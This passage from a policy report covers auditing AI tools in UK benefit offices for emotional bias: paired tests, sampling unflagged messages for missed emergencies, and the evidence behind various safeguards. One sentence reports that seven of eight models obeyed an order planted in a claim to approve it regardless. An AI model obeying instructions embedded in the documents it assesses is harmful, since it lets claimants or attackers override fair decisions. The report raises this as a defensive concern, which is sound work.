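The average gap is the difference between the two pass rates. The flip rate is the share of claims whose result changed in either direction. For the distressed version, the gap is (18 − 12) ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points, and the flip rate is (18 + 12) ÷ 200, or 15%.

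Anger clearly hurts claimants here. If it had no effect on the tool's results, a split as uneven as 4 to 20 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 audits. Of the 132 people who passed with a flat account, 20 would have faced extra checks if they had sounded angry.

The result for distress is harder to interpret. The 3-point gap could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from about −2 to +8. The office would need around 1,300 claims to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of that size. But distress changed the result for 30 claims, while a second run of identical text changed it for only 8. The tool is therefore reacting to the wording, though the changes nearly cancel out on average. Reporting both the average gap and the flip rate would show whom the tool favours and how often its results change.

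How the office should respond depends on what the tool is for. A consistent gap is a fault in a credibility tool. In a triage tool, the more important test is whether the tool still flags an emergency described with little emotion.

For a tool that writes summaries, the auditors can list the facts in each version, such as the brother's arrest and the nine days, and count how many appear in each summary. They should also have officers decide the case from the summaries, with no officer seeing more than one version.

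### Finding the cases a tool missed

In a paired audit, auditors write the emergency messages in a flat tone, so these messages may not resemble what claimants write. The real emergencies the tool missed are among the messages it did not flag. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on software that helps lawyers search documents, calls the share of unflagged items that should have been flagged "elusion."

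If 1% of messages are urgent, as assumed earlier, DWP's message tool misses about 4,100 urgent messages a month among about 1.9 million unflagged ones. Elusion, the share of unflagged messages that are urgent, is then about 0.21%, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages should contain about 21 misses. At 30 seconds a message, reading the sample would take one person a little over two working weeks.

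To estimate recall, the office samples both piles, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes:

recall = (flagged × share urgent) ÷ (flagged × share urgent + unflagged × share urgent).

Of the 104,000 flagged messages, 15.3% are urgent, as are 0.21% of the 1.9 million unflagged ones, so recall is about 80%. If readers find 21 misses in the sample, the true monthly number of misses could plausibly be between 2,500 and 6,100, which would mean a recall of 72% to 87%.

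That is precise enough to show whether DWP's tool also misses many urgent messages that lack the keywords staff used to label its training data. If a quarter of urgent messages lack those keywords and the tool catches none of those messages, the sample would contain about 57 misses instead of 21.

Much smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic about legal search software, complain that vendors promise "a margin of error of ±5%" when they mean only that they sampled 385 documents. At DWP's assumed miss rate, a sample of 385 unflagged messages would have a 44% chance of containing no missed emergencies, and the office might then report that it had looked for them and found none.

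In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter that, like DWP's tool, relied on words from a logistic regression, and tested it on 1.7 million online comments. The filter was about 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They suggest estimating misses to within 20% of the true number, which at DWP's assumed rate would mean reading about 45,000 messages. To reduce the reading, they have a second program score the unflagged messages, group them by score, and sample more from groups where misses are neither very rare nor very common. This saved up to half the reading in their simulations. People still label every sampled message, so a poor second program wastes effort but does not bias the estimate.

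The office should shuffle flagged and unflagged messages together so that reviewers don't know which ones the tool flagged. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. Two reviewers should read each message, since even experts often disagree about what counts. They should also work quickly, because some of the people whose messages they find will still need help.

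The readers can also note the tone of each urgent message to test for emotional bias. Suppose 14 of the 21 urgent messages the tool missed are flat in tone, compared with one in ten of those it caught. The tool then catches about 91% of emotional emergencies and 37% of flat ones, although its overall recall is still 80%.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

An office that finds a problem has several possible remedies. Researchers have tested some of them, though seldom on claimants and seldom on emotion.

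| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Tested with emotional stories; effective where a clear rule settles the case |
| Rewriting claims in one neutral style | Tested on social style, not emotion; mixed results |
| Asking every claimant about risk | Tested in health care, not in benefit offices |
| Human review | Tested on hiring and lending; did not stop discrimination |
| Using emotion only to speed up help | Partly in use; no published test of its effect on bias |
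| Ban on scoring sincerity | Only proposed |
| Reasons that claimants can appeal | Common in law; untested as a remedy for emotional bias |

Fixed criteria are the best-supported way to limit emotional bias, because emotional stories barely changed the models' decisions in Chun and Elkins's experiments. But when the researchers inserted a direct order to approve the case regardless, seven of the eight models complied, so an office also has to keep models from treating text in a claim as an instruction. Credibility decisions have no such criteria, but an office could replace "is this account believable?" with narrower questions, such as whether two dates conflict and whether the claimant has had a chance to explain. Nobody appears to have tested whether that removes the influence of tone.

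### Rewriting every claim in one style

If style sways a model, an office could have every claim rewritten in the same style before the model sees it. Priest tested this on 500 complaints in 36 styles each. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 texts in a plain, polite, chronological style and then chose a remedy. Its gap fell by 94% between college-educated and less educated styles, and by 87% between high and low social standing.

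Those figures are based on a three-step scale of remedies. Counting only awards of money, the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points and the social gap from 0.80 to 0.42, so about half of the social gap remained. A repeat test on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

The same rewrites instead reversed the bias of Jev, the study's probabilistic system. Jev had slightly favoured the styles of older and better educated people, but afterwards it favoured younger and less educated styles by nearly as much. An office that tested the remedy on one model and then changed supplier could introduce a new bias without noticing.

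Rewriting also did not make individual results steadier, probably because each rewrite is just another wording. Priest also tried deciding each complaint in three standard styles and using the majority decision. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of pairs of versions that got different decisions about money went from 4.1% to 3.6%, which is within the margin of error.

The models still responded to real differences in the facts almost as strongly as before. However, at least one of Priest's two checking models flagged a material factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. That would be a serious problem in an asylum claim, because an officer may treat a changed detail as a contradiction.

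Rewriting made the complaints less emotional, but Priest did not test whether it narrows a gap between distressed and flat accounts. Where distress matters, rewriting could do harm. It could remove the words that a triage tool looks for, as a chatbot could when polishing a letter, or part of the evidence of a claimant whose benefit depends on psychological distress. Priest recommends using the rewritten text only as input to the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

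A rewrite can also understate some people's needs more than others'. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* examined AI summaries of care notes. Google's Gemma model tended to describe men bluntly, as "disabled" or "unable" to do something, and women euphemistically, as needing "assistance". It also emphasized women's physical and mental health less than men's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

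Standardising what users write also raises an objection of principle. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a paper on gendered language in AI prompts, suggests this as an option but warns that it risks paternalism. Claimants have more reason to object than most users, because an office could judge them on sentences they had not written or seen.

### Asking directly, and limiting what emotion can do

An office could ask every claimant the same questions, such as whether they have food, essential medicine and a safe place to sleep tonight, instead of inferring danger from tone. Someone who writes flatly would then have the same chance to report an emergency as someone who writes in despair.

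Hospitals provide the best evidence for this. In *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019) studied 15,003 people aged 8 to 18 in a children's emergency department and found that screening more than doubled the detection of suicide risk compared with usual care. Screening is also possible on a large scale. *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening* reports that the US veterans' health service screened more than 4 million people in the 2019 fiscal year, and that 3.5% had suicidal thoughts.

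Screening questions also miss people at risk. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) compared universal screening with an algorithm that used clinical records, in 19,653 young people. The algorithm uniquely identified 127% more patients who later attempted suicide than screening did. This supports using software alongside questions, but the software analyzed medical records, not the tone of a message.

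Benefit claimants may also answer less openly than patients, especially if they fear that their answer will affect their payments or, in a joint claim, that a violent partner will read it. The office also needs staff ready to respond. If 3.5% of 100,000 claimants reported suicidal thoughts, 3,500 people would need a call.

Another approach is to use signs of emotion only in a claimant's favour. A distress flag could move a message to the top of the queue, but the lack of one would never count against anyone, and the officer deciding the claim would never see the flag. DWP's tools already come close to this, since the department uses their flags to prioritise messages and not to decide entitlement. To keep flags out of entitlement decisions, an office could store them apart from the claim file and delete them once someone has responded. People who show little emotion in their writing would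 still wait longer whenever others moved ahead of them, so this rule works best together with direct questions.

A ban on scoring sincerity would go further and forbid software from rating whether a claimant's emotion seems genuine. An inspector could enforce the ban with a paired audit, but not just by reading a program's output. If the score changes consistently when only the tone changes, the tool is breaking the rule, whatever its supplier calls the score.

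### Human review and reasons

Leaving the decision to a person, as agencies usually promise when software raises concerns, may not prevent bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow the advice of a system that had not been programmed for fairness as one that had. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An officer with a backlog may likewise have little reason to question a score that lets her close a file.

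Human review sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites research in which British child welfare experts corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The child welfare experts may have done better because they knew things about a family that the software did not. An asylum officer who reads the same statement as the software has less additional information for judging its score.

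An agency can test whether the tool's scores sway its reviewers by giving different officers the same file with a high score, a low score or no score, and comparing their decisions. If the score changes the decisions a lot, human review offers little protection against a biased tool. Briefing officers about trauma is not a proven safeguard either, since a similar instruction made mock jurors more sceptical of every complainant.

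Written reasons let a claimant challenge a bad inference if they cite something she can answer. Her lawyer can argue against "Your account lacked emotion" but has almost no argument against "your account was not credible." Written reasons don't reveal influences that the officer leaves out, and they don't help someone whose emergency the software missed. In its published record of the journal tool, DWP entered "N/A" under appeals and review. An office could still show claimants any software-written summary of their case and let them correct it, as they can correct an interview record.

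### Testing again after a fix

Amsterdam's experience shows why one audit is not enough. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), the city tried from 2021 to build a fair algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. It revised the model after tests revealed bias, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women. The city then scrapped the system.

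An office should therefore repeat the paired audit on the live system after any remedy, and whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the threshold for a flag. It should keep some test claims hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the tool until it passes. It should also keep sampling unflagged messages for as long as the tool is in use, because the way claimants write changes, particularly as more of them ask chatbots for help.
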